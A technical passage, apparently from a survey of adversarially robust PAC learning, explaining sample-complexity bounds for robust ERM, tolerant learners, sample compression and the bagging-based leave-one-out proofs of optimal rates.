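for every halfspace. Choose their signs so that their sum is not negative. Now ask for a halfspace that is robustly correct on the examples with a_i > 0 and fails on the rest. It would need s_i > γ where a_i > 0 and s_i ≤ γ elsewhere, which makes the sum of the terms a_i(s_i - γ) positive. But that sum equals -γ(a_1 + ... + a_n), which is zero or negative. No halfspace produces this pattern, so the robust loss class cannot shatter p+2 examples. It does shatter p+1 examples that are far enough apart, so v = p+1, exactly the VC dimension of halfspaces.

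If the adversary can also move inputs without limit along some directions, each independent direction lowers v by one. This agrees with the value r found earlier for halfspaces with only r fixed features.

RERM therefore learns halfspaces with on the order of (p + log(1/δ))/ε² examples in the agnostic case. For Euclidean balls the lower bound from RS_U has the same order, so an improper learner could save at most a constant factor. In the realizable case the standard analysis of RERM leaves a possible extra factor of log(1/ε). Cullina and colleagues point out that minimizing the number of robust errors, as RERM requires, is impractical, and that practitioners replace the error count with a smooth loss and search for the worst perturbation only approximately.

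### At most k perturbations of each input

In a second favourable case, H needs only a finite VC dimension d, but each U(x) must contain at most k points. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018) proved in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* that (d k log k + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are then enough, up to a constant. They treated robust learning as a game in which the adversary puts increasing weight on the perturbations that the learner gets wrong, and their algorithm returns a random mixture of hypotheses. The mixture makes the computation easier, but the bound follows from uniform convergence, so it also holds for RERM.

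The factor k comes from a loose upper bound on the number of failure patterns. The 2018 proof numbers the perturbations of each x from 1 to k, then treats the errors on first perturbations, second perturbations and so on as k separate classes, as if the learner could choose a different hypothesis for each. By Sauer's lemma, n examples then allow at most (en/d)^(dk) patterns of failure, which is below 2^n once n reaches 2dk log_2(3k).

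But a single h determines all k labels at once. Which of n examples it fails on depends only on how it labels at most nk points, and H can label those points in at most (enk/d)^d ways. If the loss class shatters n examples, then 2^n ≤ (enk/d)^d, so n is at most of order d log k. With d = 10 and k = 1,000, the first count bounds v by about 231,000, and this one bounds it by 153.

In 2019, Montasser and colleagues were the first to reach a dependence of roughly log k, but their learner was improper, and they did not know whether RERM could match it. The later, 2022 version of the paper by Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour settled the question by showing that v is at most of order d log k. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025) used that bound to build the learners in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*.

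Proper learners cannot entirely avoid a dependence on log k. In the class with 3m centres, each perturbation set must contain one negative point for every hypothesis that fails there. For m = 10, that is about ten million points per set, and ten examples are too few for a proper learner. In general, m is at least about a third of log_2 k, so a proper learner sometimes needs a number of examples proportional to log k even when d = 1. Improper learners avoid this dependence because the bagging bound holds for every perturbation set.

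For digital images, log_2 k is large. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values. If the adversary can raise or lower each by up to 8 levels, a picture has up to 17^3,072 perturbations, and log_2 k is about 12,600. RERM is still guaranteed to succeed given enough examples for any class with a finite VC dimension, but the number of examples the guarantee requires grows with the number of pixels as well as with d.

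### Competing at a larger radius

The impossibility result depends on isolated points where a hypothesis fails. Changing the learner's benchmark can make these points matter less. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, let the adversary move an input by up to γ, but compare the learner with the lowest robust risk that H achieves at the larger radius (1+τ)γ, where the user chooses the tolerance τ > 0. They argue that nobody knows exactly which radius is right, so it makes little sense to require the best possible result for one precise value.

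Tolerance can reduce accuracy. In the earlier example with x uniform on [0, 1], the best threshold has robust risk 0.2 at reach 0.1. With τ = 0.5, the learner is compared with the best threshold at reach 0.15, which has robust risk 0.3. The learner may therefore meet its target even if its robust risk at reach 0.1 is 0.1 higher than the best threshold's. If the data leave a wide gap around the boundary, the best robust risk is the same at both reaches, and tolerance causes no such loss.

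The simplest of the tolerant learners to analyse is RERM-and-smooth, from the 2025 paper. It runs RERM at the larger radius and obtains a hypothesis g. To classify an input z, it then takes the majority label of g over the small ball of radius τγ around z. The analysis has three steps:

1. Suppose the smoothed classifier fails on (x, y), so that it mislabels some z within γ of x. Then g mislabels at least half of the small ball around z. This ball lies inside the ball of radius (1+τ)γ around x and takes up a share (τ/(1+τ))^p of its volume.
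2. Since H has a finite VC dimension, there is a finite set of points in the large ball that meets every region of this share or a third of it that a member of H labels uniformly. The set needs only about d(1+1/τ)^p points, so g also fails at one of these.
3. The smoothed classifier thus fails only where g fails against an adversary with finitely many perturbations. For that adversary the bound of order d log k applies, with log k about log d + p log(1+1/τ).

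The learner never has to construct the finite sets, which appear only in the proof. In the agnostic case, the 2025 paper instead uses a grid that the learner does know. RERM considers only the perturbations on the grid, and the final classifier gives each input the label of its nearest grid point. The two papers together give these bounds for Euclidean space, up to constants and some logarithmic factors:

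| Tolerant learner | Setting | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perturb-and-smooth (2023) | realizable | d(1+1/τ)^O(p)/ε |
| Compression (2023) | agnostic | dp log(1+1/τ)/ε² |
| RERM-and-smooth (2025) | realizable | (d(log d + p log(1+1/τ)) + log(1/δ))/ε |
| RERM on a grid (2025) | agnostic | (dp(log(1+1/τ) + log p) + log(1/δ))/ε² |

"Realizable" here means some hypothesis is perfectly robust at the larger radius. Perturb-and-smooth moves each training point at random, trains an ordinary learner on the result and smooths its output. The compression learner uses a small part of the training data to describe its final classifier. The first two rows differ greatly even for moderate values such as p = 10 and τ = 0.1, where (1+1/τ)^p is about 26 billion and p log_2(1+1/τ) is about 35.

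Ashtiani and colleagues call their 2025 learners "almost proper" because the output is a member of H with a slightly altered boundary. They also proved that tolerance alone does not make fully proper learning possible. The class in their proof again has d = 1, but each hypothesis now fails on a sequence of points that converges to the centre, at distances γ/q, γ/q², γ/q³ and so on. Here q is a prime unique to that hypothesis, which keeps the sequences separate. Every ball around the centre contains points of the sequence, so the hypothesis fails at the smaller radius exactly when it fails at the larger one. The earlier argument against proper learners therefore still applies. But the smoothing step removes these failures, because a sequence of isolated points has no length or volume and never forms a majority.

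RERM needs no smoothing if H rules out isolated failures. One such condition, from *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2023), is that whenever a hypothesis gives some label at a perturbation within the smaller reach, it gives the same label throughout a small ball that contains the perturbation and lies within the larger reach. RERM at the larger reach is then a tolerant proper learner, with a sample size proportional to d times the logarithm of the number of small balls needed to cover the perturbations. Halfspaces satisfy this condition, but the hypotheses in the table do not.

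### Robustness to most perturbations

In 2022, Alexander Robey and colleagues proposed a different relaxation, which changes the loss to count a failure only if the classifier mislabels more than a share ρ of the perturbations. The share is measured under a fixed probability distribution, such as the uniform one on a ball. An isolated mislabeled perturbation then has no effect, so one might expect proper learning to become possible.

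Proper learning can still fail when a hypothesis is allowed to mislabel a share ρ of each ball. Raman and colleagues rebuilt the class with regions in place of points. In each ball, all hypotheses mislabel one common region whose share is exactly ρ. A hypothesis that should fail in that ball also mislabels a small private region, which pushes the total above ρ. The private regions do not overlap, so d is still 1, and every proper learner again has a risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. A majority vote of three hypotheses still solves the problem, because it is wrong only on the common region, and a share of exactly ρ does not count as a failure.

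The sharp cut-off at ρ is an obstacle because a tiny change in a hypothesis can turn success into failure. Raman and colleagues showed that ERM works for every class with finite VC dimension if the loss grows gradually with the share of mislabelled perturbations. When the same random perturbation is applied to every training point, the results form an ordinary sample, on which the error rates of all hypotheses converge uniformly. Averaging over perturbations preserves this convergence, as does applying a loss that varies continuously with the average. If the loss has slope at most L, ERM needs about (dL² + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors.

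They then used a gradual loss to deal with the sharp one. The learner aims for a share of at most ρ but competes with the best hypothesis at a stricter level ρ* < ρ. The gradual loss rises linearly from 0 at ρ* to 1 at ρ, so it always lies between the lenient loss, which has its cut-off at ρ, and the strict loss, which has its cut-off at ρ*. A hypothesis that minimizes the strict loss on the sample therefore has a low gradual loss there too. By uniform convergence, its gradual loss is also low on new data, and its lenient loss is no higher. Because the line has slope 1/(ρ-ρ*), the learner needs about d/((ρ-ρ*)²ε²) examples plus the usual term for δ, again up to logarithmic factors.

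One consequence is that after about d/(ρ²ε²) examples, the output of unmodified RERM is, compared with the best fully robust hypothesis in H, robust to all but a share ρ of the perturbations. This holds for any measure on the perturbations fixed in advance. So even where RERM fails against a worst-case adversary, its failures cover only a small part of each perturbation set.

An adversary may still easily find the perturbations that cause errors. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all the volume of a ball of radius γ lies close to any hyperplane through its centre. A halfspace can therefore mislabel just 1% of the ball and still have its boundary only about 0.04γ from the centre, so the adversary can cause an error with a perturbation about 4% of the maximum size. Robustness to 99% of random perturbations is thus a reasonable goal against noise but a weak one against an adversary who searches for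 errors.

### What relaxed targets still buy

When Ashtiani and colleagues introduced tolerance in 2023, its main attraction was that the bounds on the number of examples were linear in d, unlike the best bound then known without tolerance. Saving examples is no longer a reason to adopt tolerance, because the rates of Hanneke and Shaeiri require no tolerance and do not depend on p. The tolerant bounds carry an additional factor of about p log(1+1/τ), which is more than 10,000 for 3,072 coordinates and τ = 0.1. These are upper bounds, so the tolerant learners may need fewer examples than their analysis guarantees.

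The remaining advantage of RERM-and-smooth is that it trains and stores only one model, while an improper learner that votes has to train and store several. It shifts computation to test time, since smoothing requires many evaluations of the model around each input. Perturb-and-smooth is even simpler because it uses an ordinary learner and never has to solve the robust minimization problem. Practitioners already train on noisy copies of the data and smooth the result, and Ashtiani and colleagues gave the first PAC guarantee for that practice. They also showed that the method can fail without tolerance. The guarantee is limited to inputs with few dimensions because the sample size is exponential in p.

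Robustness to most perturbations is the only one of these relaxations that gives a fully proper learner for every class with a finite VC dimension, provided the learner is compared with the best hypothesis in H under a stricter robustness requirement. This matters to someone who must deploy a member of H, such as a network that has to fit on a particular device, and who expects random disturbances more than deliberate attacks. Against deliberate attacks, a guarantee for every such class still requires a learner that can output predictors outside H, with or without tolerance.

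## How was finite VC dimension first shown to suffice, and at what price?

To prove that a finite VC dimension is enough, Montasser and colleagues designed a learner in 2019 that runs RERM on many small subsamples and combines the results in a majority vote. In the realizable case, it needs at most of order

(d·d*/ε) log(d·d*/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε

examples, and a reduction extends the result to the agnostic case. The linear bounds of 2026 have superseded this one, whose factor d·d* can be exponential in d.

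The proof first finds a vote with no robust errors on the training sample, then shows that such a vote also does well on new data. It is easier to begin with the second part because it explains why the learner has the form it does.

### Classifiers that a few examples determine

An improper learner could memorise its training sample, so making no errors on it guarantees little. Montasser and colleagues ruled out memorisation with sample compression, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1986. A compression scheme selects a few training examples from which a fixed rule can rebuild a classifier that is correct on the whole sample.

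Suppose H contains the intervals on a line and the adversary can move a number by up to 0.1. The learner can return the interval that starts 0.1 below the lowest positive example and ends 0.1 above the highest. This interval covers every perturbation of the positive examples. If the sample is robustly realizable, it also avoids every perturbation of the negative examples, because any interval that is robust on the sample contains this one. The lowest and highest positive examples therefore determine the classifier, however large the sample is.

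Now suppose that s of the m training examples determine the classifier. For any fixed choice of s positions in the sample, the other m-s examples are independent of the resulting classifier. If its robust risk is above ε, it is robustly correct on all of them with probability at most (1-ε)^(m-s), which is below e^(-ε(m-s)). There are m^s ways to choose the positions in order. Adding up the probabilities shows that, with probability at least 1-δ, every classifier that can arise in this way and has no robust error on the sample has robust risk at most

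(s ln m + ln(1/δ))/(m-s).

The argument is the same as Littlestone and Warmuth's for ordinary loss. It requires only that each fresh example exposes a bad classifier with probability above ε, whether the error occurs at x or at one of its perturbations. With ε = δ = 0.01, this bound gives 1,981 examples for the intervals.

For a general class, the learner therefore has to find a classifier that makes no robust errors on the sample and is determined by a small number of examples.

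### Building the vote

The learner first runs RERM on every subsample of n training examples, where n is of order d. This gives at most (em/n)^n candidate hypotheses. Each is robustly correct on the n examples it was trained on but may fail at some perturbation of almost any other example.

Next, the learner inflates the sample by replacing each example with all its perturbations, which keep the example's label. The labels cannot conflict, because some hypothesis in H is robustly correct on the whole sample. The inflated sample is usually infinite, but the later boosting step works on a finite set.

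The learner makes the set finite by grouping perturbations that have the same correct label and on which every candidate makes the same prediction. A vote of candidates that is correct on one member of a group is correct on all of them, so one representative per group is enough. Sauer's lemma, applied with the roles of hypotheses and points swapped, bounds the number of groups. Over all points, M hypotheses produce at most (eM/d*)^d* patterns of predictions if M ≥ d*, and the two possible labels at most double this number. Setting M to the number of candidates gives at most about (e²m/d)^(d·d*) representatives.

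A small example uses thresholds with a reach of 0.1 and n = 2. The training points 0.2 and 0.5 have label -1 and 0.8 has label +1. RERM may return any threshold that is robust on its subsample, for instance these:

| Subsample | Threshold t | Perturbations it mislabels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.75 | from 0.7 up to 0.75 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.45 | from 0.45 to 0.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.65 | none |

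Only three patterns of right and wrong answers occur on the three intervals that make up the inflated sample, and the points 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 can represent them. At each of these points, at least two of the three thresholds are correct, so their majority vote is correct on all three intervals.

A simple majority of all candidates need not be correct everywhere, so in general the learner has to choose its voters. It does this by boosting, a method that repeatedly looks for a hypothesis that does well on the points where earlier ones failed. Boosting works here if, for every way of distributing weight over the representatives, some candidate mislabels less than a third of the weight. Such a candidate exists for the following reasons:

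1. Some hypothesis in H labels every representative correctly, so learning from the weighted representatives is an ordinary realizable problem for a class of VC dimension d.
2. By ordinary PAC theory, some n representatives have the property that any member of H that is correct on all of them mislabels less than a third of the weight.
3. Each of these n points is a perturbation of some training example. RERM, run on those training examples, returns a hypothesis that is correct on all their perturbations, including the n points.

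In the third step, the learner can store a training example in place of its perturbations, because RERM ensures the correct label at every point the adversary could reach from that example.

The boosting algorithm, α-Boost, starts by giving every representative equal weight. After each round, it reduces the weight of every representative that the round's candidate labelled correctly. These representatives hold at least two thirds of the weight each time, so the total falls exponentially. If the candidates kept mislabelling a representative, its weight would eventually exceed the total, which is impossible. With R representatives and a suitable step size, 108 ln R rounds are enough to give the correct label at least 5/9 of the votes at every representative.

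Finally, the learner reduces the vote to order d* members, which changes each label's share of the votes by less than 1/18 at every point. The correct label still has more than half the votes, so the reduced vote has no robust errors on the training sample.

### The size of the bound

The final classifier consists of order d* voters, and RERM rebuilds each voter from order d training examples, so s is of order d·d*. Substituting this into the compression bound gives the sample complexity at the start of this section, where the logarithm comes from the bound's ln m factor.

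The number of points the vote must classify correctly determines how many voters it needs. Without an adversary there are only m such points, so order log m rounds of boosting are enough. The table compares this with the robust cases, leaving out constants.

| Setting | Voters | Stored examples |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | log m | d log m |
| At most k perturbations of each input | log(mk) | d log(mk) |
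| Any perturbation sets, before thinning | d·d* log(m/d) | d²·d* log(m/d) |
| Any perturbation sets, after thinning | d* | d·d* |

The product is exponential in d when d* is. Assouad's bound, d* < 2^(d+1), has a short proof. Suppose d* were at least 2^(d+1). Then H would contain 2^(d+1) hypotheses such that, for every way of assigning them labels, some point receives those labels from them. We can give each hypothesis a different string of d+1 bits and, for each position i, choose a point that every hypothesis labels with its i-th bit. Since the hypotheses use every string of d+1 bits, H would shatter these d+1 points, which contradicts the definition of d.

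A finite class attains the largest possible d* for d = 10. Let H contain 2,047 hypotheses, and let X contain one point for each of the 2^2,047 patterns of labels they could assign to a point. Then d* = 2,047 by construction. Shattering 11 points would take 2,048 hypotheses, so d is 10.

For this class, d·d* is 20,470 before including constants and logarithmic factors and dividing by ε. For d = 20, the product can reach almost 42 million. For halfspaces through the origin, d* equals d, so the product is d², which is 100 for d = 10. In *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (2020), Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro noted that d* is also at most polynomial in d for some neural networks.

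The logarithm and ε increase these numbers considerably. If the vote stores exactly d·d* examples, with the hidden constants set to 1, and ε = δ = 0.01, the compression bound requires about 117,000 examples for the halfspaces and 35.6 million for a class with d* = 2,047, compared with a d/ε of 1,000.

The amount of computation is also an obstacle. With m examples, the learner makes order m^d calls to RERM and uses order m^(d·d*) time and memory for the boosting weights. At d = 10 and 35.6 million examples, there are about 10^69 subsamples of size ten, and the bound on the number of representatives has about 152,000 digits. Montasser and colleagues acknowledged that their learning rule might not be practical and presented it mainly as evidence that researchers should consider bagging and other ensemble methods.

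### A cost of robustness or of the proof

For seven years, nobody knew whether robust learning could require d·d*/ε examples. The known lower bounds could not settle this because they grow with RS_U, which is at most d.

There was good reason to suspect that the proof overstated the sample complexity. Montasser and colleagues had adapted a compression scheme that Moran and Yehudayoff (2015) designed for ordinary learning in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes*. That scheme also uses order d* voters with order d examples each, although ordinary learning needs only about d/ε examples. So compression can overstate the sample complexity by a factor of d* even without an adversary.

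The class of 2,047 hypotheses also shows that a large d* does not by itself make a class hard to learn. By a union bound over its members, RERM alone learns it robustly from (ln 2,047 + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, which is 1,223 for ε = δ = 0.01. But this example could not settle the question either, since another class might combine a large d* with the properties that make every proper learner fail.

There were also reasons to suspect that the factor of d* came from robustness itself. In ordinary learning, d* enters only if the number of stored examples must stay fixed as m grows. If that number can grow, log m voters are enough, and the compression bound exceeds the optimal rate only by logarithmic factors. When each training example has infinitely many perturbations, log m voters may no longer be enough, and the 2019 argument has a factor of d* even before thinning. Uniform convergence, the other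 standard method, did not help because in the robust setting it can fail even when d = 1.

The product of d and d* is hard to avoid as long as the proof stores the voters one by one. Each voter needs its own set of order d examples, and the vote needs order d* voters to be correct at every perturbation. The compression bound also grows with every stored example, because each one multiplies the number of classifiers the learner could have returned.

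Montasser and colleagues asked in 2019 whether a new analysis or a different learner could make the dependence on d linear. They suggested that progress on compression might help. Sally Floyd and Manfred Warmuth had conjectured in 1995 that every class has an ordinary compression scheme of size order d, and this was still open. In 2022, Montasser and colleagues designed an optimal learner for each pair (H, U) and showed that their earlier one was far from optimal for some pairs. They also conjectured a bound linear in d. In February 2025, Ashtiani and colleagues still described the known bounds as exponential in the VC dimension.

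In *Sample Compression Scheme Reductions* (2024), Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami asked whether an ordinary compression scheme always leads to a robust one of the same order of size. They also constructed a class that is robustly learnable but has no robust compression scheme of bounded size. This class must have infinite VC dimension, because the 2019 construction provides a bounded scheme whenever d is finite, so the example leaves the question about d·d* open.

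The 2026 results showed that the factor d* was an artifact of the proof. Montasser still combines on the order of d* robust fits in a vote, but replaces the compression bound with an analysis that leaves out one training example at a time, so the sample size no longer depends on how many examples it takes to describe the vote.

The progress on compression that Montasser and colleagues had hoped for came a few months later, in November 2026. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof, found by a system of AI agents, that every class has an ordinary compression scheme of size order d² log² d. The scheme stores a set of unlabelled points rather than storing each voter separately. For each way that H can label these points, the first matching hypothesis in a fixed order becomes a voter. Another order d log d labelled examples determine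 the voters' weights. A few stored points can therefore specify a very large number of voters, and the size no longer depends on d*.

This scheme does not carry over directly to robust learning. The unlabelled points would have to come from the inflated sample, and a stored training example does not identify which of its perturbations the scheme needs. Even if someone solved this problem, the standard compression bound would give a sample complexity of about d²/ε, a factor of d above the optimal rate.

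## How many examples are enough in the realizable case?

If some hypothesis in H is perfectly robust, then of order

(d + log(1/δ))/ε

examples are enough, whatever the perturbation sets. This is also the optimal rate for ordinary PAC learning. Montasser published the first proof in August 2026. Hanneke and Shaeiri, who worked independently, published a different one in September. Both papers disclose that AI models helped to develop the ideas.

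The two learners use bagging, a heuristic that Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. They train with RERM on many random subsamples and give each resulting classifier one vote.

The new proofs count leave-one-out errors instead of relying on sample compression, as the 2019 proof did. A leave-one-out error occurs when a classifier trained on all the examples but one is not robustly correct on the one left out. If few of the examples produce such an error, a classifier trained this way also does well on new data.

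### A vote over every subset

Hanneke and Shaeiri call their algorithm binomial bagging. It has two steps:

1. Run RERM on every subset of the m training examples, from the empty set to the full sample. This gives 2^m hypotheses, which we can call fits.
2. Label any input z with the label that most of the fits give it. Ties go to +1.

The name comes from describing the vote in terms of a uniformly random subset, which keeps each example with probability 1/2, so its size has a binomial distribution. Twenty examples have more than a million subsets, so running the algorithm in this form is impractical, but fits to randomly chosen subsets can approximate the vote. The RERM rule must be deterministic and ignore the order of the examples.

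The class on which every proper learner fails is a good first test. In the part of that class with 3m centres, no two hypotheses output -1 at the same point. If a realizable sample consists of these centres, all labelled +1, and the vote trained without example i mislabels some z in U(x_i), then more than half of the fits that omit example i output -1 at z. Only one hypothesis g outputs -1 at z, so RERM returned g for more than half of the subsets that omit i.

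The hypothesis g fails on no training example other than i. If it also failed on another example j, RERM could return g only for subsets that omit both i and j. These are just half of the subsets that omit i, but RERM returns g for more than half of them. Each leave-one-out error therefore has its own hypothesis, which RERM returns for more than a quarter of all subsets. At most three hypotheses can be returned that often, so the vote makes at most three leave-one-out errors, however large the sample is and however badly RERM chooses among the hypotheses that fit.

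### At most 60d leave-one-out errors

In a general class, many hypotheses can err at the same perturbation, so this count no longer works. Hanneke and Shaeiri replace it with Sauer's lemma and prove that binomial bagging makes at most 60d leave-one-out errors on every robustly realizable sample, regardless of its size.

Let q be the number of errors, and assume d ≥ 1, since a class with d = 0 has only one hypothesis. For each error i, we fix one perturbation z_i in U(x_i) that the vote trained without example i mislabels. We call these q perturbations the witnesses.

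1. *Many fits err at many witnesses.* Half of all subsets omit example i, and at least half of the fits from those subsets mislabel z_i. So at least a quarter of all fits err at any given witness, and the average fit errs at q/4 witnesses or more. Let s be the share of fits that err at q/5 or more. No fit errs at more than q witnesses, so the average is at most sq + (1-s)q/5. This can reach q/4 only if s is at least 1/16.

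2. *There are few error patterns.* The error pattern of a fit is the set of witnesses it mislabels. Since the correct labels are fixed, the pattern depends only on how the fit labels the q witnesses. By Sauer's lemma, H can produce at most (eq/d)^d patterns when q ≥ d. The fits from step 1 have to share these patterns, so some pattern with at least q/5 errors comes from at least 2^m/(16(eq/d)^d) different subsets.

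3. *Fits with the same pattern omit the same examples.* The sample is robustly realizable, so RERM returns a hypothesis that is correct on every perturbation of every example it trains on. A fit can therefore mislabel z_i only if its subset omits example i. All the subsets behind the pattern in step 2 must omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(m-q/5) subsets do so.

The number of subsets in step 2 cannot exceed the number in step 3. Dividing both by 2^m and rearranging gives

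2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only as a power of q, so q cannot be large. At q = 60d, the left side is 2^(12d), or 4,096^d, and the right side is about 16 × 163.1^d. For d = 1 these are 4,096 and about 2,610, so the inequality is false, and the gap is wider for larger d. The inequality is also false for every larger q, because each further error multiplies the left side by about 1.15 and the right side by less than 1.02. Hence q is below 60d. If q is below d, this bound already holds.

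### Why the perturbation sets drop out

The proof uses the richness of H only in step 2, where it counts the ways H can label q fixed points. The ordinary VC dimension bounds this number. U determines which points can serve as witnesses, but once the witnesses are fixed, the size and shape of U(x) don't matter, even if U(x) is infinite.

Uniform convergence cannot use this, because each hypothesis may fail at a different perturbation of the same example. One perturbation per example is enough for a majority vote, because the vote fails at a perturbation z only if at least half of its members fail at z.

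Montasser expresses the difference through the order of two operations, averaging over fits and taking the worst perturbation. Consider these two quantities, each averaged over examples (x, y):

- the share of fits that mislabel at least one z in U(x)
- the largest share of fits that mislabel the same z, over all z in U(x).

The first quantity is the expected robust risk of a single RERM. Its supremum over z is inside the average over fits, so the adversary can choose a different perturbation for each fit. In the second quantity, the supremum is outside the average, so the adversary must use one perturbation against all the fits. For some classes with d = 1, the first quantity stays above a positive constant however many examples RERM receives. The second always falls to zero. When we require a fixed share of the fits to err, it falls at a rate of about d/m or faster, where m is the sample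 size.

Suppose the fits are h_10, h_01 and h_11 from the earlier table of four hypotheses. On the example (x_1, +1), h_10 errs at e_1 and h_11 errs at f_1, while h_01 is correct everywhere. An adversary that sees which fit it is facing can defeat two of the three, so the first quantity is 2/3. No single perturbation defeats more than one fit, so the second quantity is 1/3. The same holds for x_2.

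### Montasser's proof with bootstrap samples

Montasser's learner trains on bootstrap samples, each formed by drawing m times with replacement from the m examples. Montasser first analyzes the vote over all m^m possible sequences of draws.

The proof starts from a result that *Majority-of-Three* (Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2024) proved for ERM in ordinary realizable learning. If two ERM fits come from independent samples of size m, both err on the same fresh point with probability at most cd/m, where c is a universal constant. A single fit's error probability can be larger by a factor of about log(m/d).

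To see why a second fit removes the logarithm, let p_x be the probability that a fit mislabels x. Two independent fits both mislabel x with probability p_x². Let level i contain the points with p_x between 2^(-i) and 2^(1-i). Its total mass is at most of order i2^i d/m, because with more mass, the sample would contain enough points from the level to bring ERM's average error there below 2^(-i). Both fits therefore err on level i with probability at most of order 2^(-2i) · i2^i d/m = i2^(-i) d/m, which sums over all levels to a constant times d/m. With a single fit, the bound for level i would be of order i d/m, which does not shrink as i grows.

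Montasser brings in the adversary as follows:

1. Choose one perturbation φ(x) in U(x) for every x, without looking at the sample. Applying H to φ(x) instead of x gives a class of VC dimension at most d. RERM is correct on every perturbation of its training examples, including φ(x), so it acts as an ERM for this class. The bound of Aden-Ali and colleagues therefore applies to any φ.
2. In particular, it applies when φ(x) is the perturbation that the largest share of fits mislabels, or comes arbitrarily close to that share. Call the largest share a(x, y). The average of a(x, y)² is then at most cd/m.
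3. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a(x, y) is at least θ is at most cd/(θ²m).

The choice in step 2 is possible because the worst perturbation depends on the distribution of all fits. A perturbation chosen to defeat a particular fit would depend on that fit's training sample, so step 1 would no longer apply.

For the leave-one-out bound, Montasser applies this result to the uniform distribution over a fixed sample of m examples, and each fit now uses m-1 draws from it. Any given example is missing from at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the possible sequences of draws. If the vote trained without example i fails at z_i, then at least half of the fits trained without example i err there, which is at least 1/(2e), or about 18%, of all fits. By step 3 with θ = 1/(2e), the vote can fail in this way for at most about 59cd examples.

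Both proofs fix the perturbations before considering individual fits, and both use the fact that a fit errs only on examples it was not trained on. Hanneke and Shaeiri then count subsets directly, while Montasser relies on a theorem about ordinary learning. Montasser's constants are much larger because the proof by Aden-Ali and colleagues gives a c of roughly 1,800, which makes the leave-one-out bound more than 100,000d instead of 60d. Montasser notes that the classical bound for a single ERM fit would also work, but with an extra factor of log(m/d).

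Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, strengthened the bound on joint errors so that it also controls how far the overlap between two fits deviates from its average. They used the stronger bound to prove that a majority vote of three ERM fits, trained on separate thirds of the sample, attains the optimal rate in ordinary realizable learning. With an adversary, a vote may need many more fits.

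### From leave-one-out errors to expected risk

Suppose the learner trains on m examples and we test it on one more from the same distribution. All m+1 examples are independent draws from D, so each is equally likely to be the one used for the test. The expected robust risk therefore equals the expected number of leave-one-out errors on m+1 examples, divided by m+1. For binomial bagging it is at most

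60d/(m+1).

With d = 10 and a target of 0.05 for the expected robust risk, this gives 600/0.05 = 12,000 examples. The size of this number comes more from the proof than from the difficulty of the problem. The constant 60 has to cover d = 1, but for d = 10 the inequality above already fails at q = 349. There can therefore be at most 348 errors, and about 7,000 examples are enough.

Hanneke and Shaeiri also mention an information-theoretic argument, and working it out gives a still smaller constant. We form a random subset by tossing a coin for each example to decide whether to keep it. The resulting fit errs at z_i with probability at least 1/2 if the subset omits example i, and never if the subset contains it. Whether the fit errs at z_i therefore provides at least 0.31 bits of information, on average, about the i-th toss. Since the tosses are independent, the whole error pattern provides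 at least 0.31q bits about them. But Sauer's lemma allows at most (eq/d)^d patterns, so the pattern can provide at most d log_2(eq/d) bits. Hence 0.31q ≤ d log_2(eq/d), which implies that q is at most about 18d.

The best possible constant cannot be much below 1, because the perturbation set U(x) = {x} is allowed and reduces the problem to ordinary learning. For that problem, David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth designed the one-inclusion graph algorithm, which makes at most d leave-one-out errors, and this bound is optimal, as Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues recount in *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (2023). The table compares the results for d = 10 and an expected risk of 0.05.

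| Argument | Leave-one-out errors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Counting subsets, general bound 60d | 600 | 12,000 |
| Counting subsets, solved for d = 10 | 348 | 6,960 |
| Information in the error pattern | 180 | 3,600 |
| No adversary, one-inclusion graph | 10 | 200 |

These arguments do not show how much of the remaining factor of 18 is due to the adversary and how much to the analysis.

### From expected risk to high probability

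PAC learning requires the risk to be small with probability at least 1-δ, not just on average. Markov's inequality gives this guarantee from a bound on the expected risk, but that bound must be εδ, which requires 60d/(εδ) examples. For d = 10, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is 1.2 million examples.

A low leave-one-out error alone cannot guarantee a better high-probability bound than Markov's inequality gives. In ordinary learning, the one-inclusion graph algorithm has the best possible leave-one-out bound, yet for some classes and distributions a version of it has a risk of order d/(δm) with probability δ, the largest order that Markov's inequality allows.

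Hanneke and Shaeiri avoid this problem with a technique from the 2023 paper by Aden-Ali and colleagues. For each t from m/4 to m-1, they train a separate classifier f_t on the first t examples to arrive. Each f_t is itself a vote over subsets, and the final classifier is the majority vote of the f_t.

We can test f_t on example t+1, which it has not seen. Counting the errors over all t gives a total that we can analyse in two directions:

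- *Forwards.* Given the first t examples, the probability of an error on the next one is exactly the robust risk of f_t. The total number of errors therefore stays close to the sum of the robust risks.
- *Backwards.* Suppose we know which examples are the first t+1 but not their order. Each of them is equally likely to come last, so the probability that f_t errs on the last one is at most 60d/(t+1), by the leave-one-out bound. Summed over t from m/4 to m-1, this is at most 60d ln 4, or about 83d.

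The sum of the risks is thus of order d. Concentration inequalities for martingales add only a term of order log(1/δ). Dividing by the number of classifiers, 3m/4, gives an average robust risk of order (d + log(1/δ))/m. The learner leaves out the first quarter because classifiers trained on very few examples contribute too many errors, and starting the sum at t = 1 would make it grow like d log m.

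It remains to bound the risk of the final vote. If it fails on (x, y), then at some z in U(x) at least half of the f_t are wrong, so at least half of them fail robustly on (x, y). The robust risk of the vote is therefore at most twice the average risk of the f_t. With the constants of Aden-Ali and colleagues, it is at most

9.64(60d + ln(2/δ))/m

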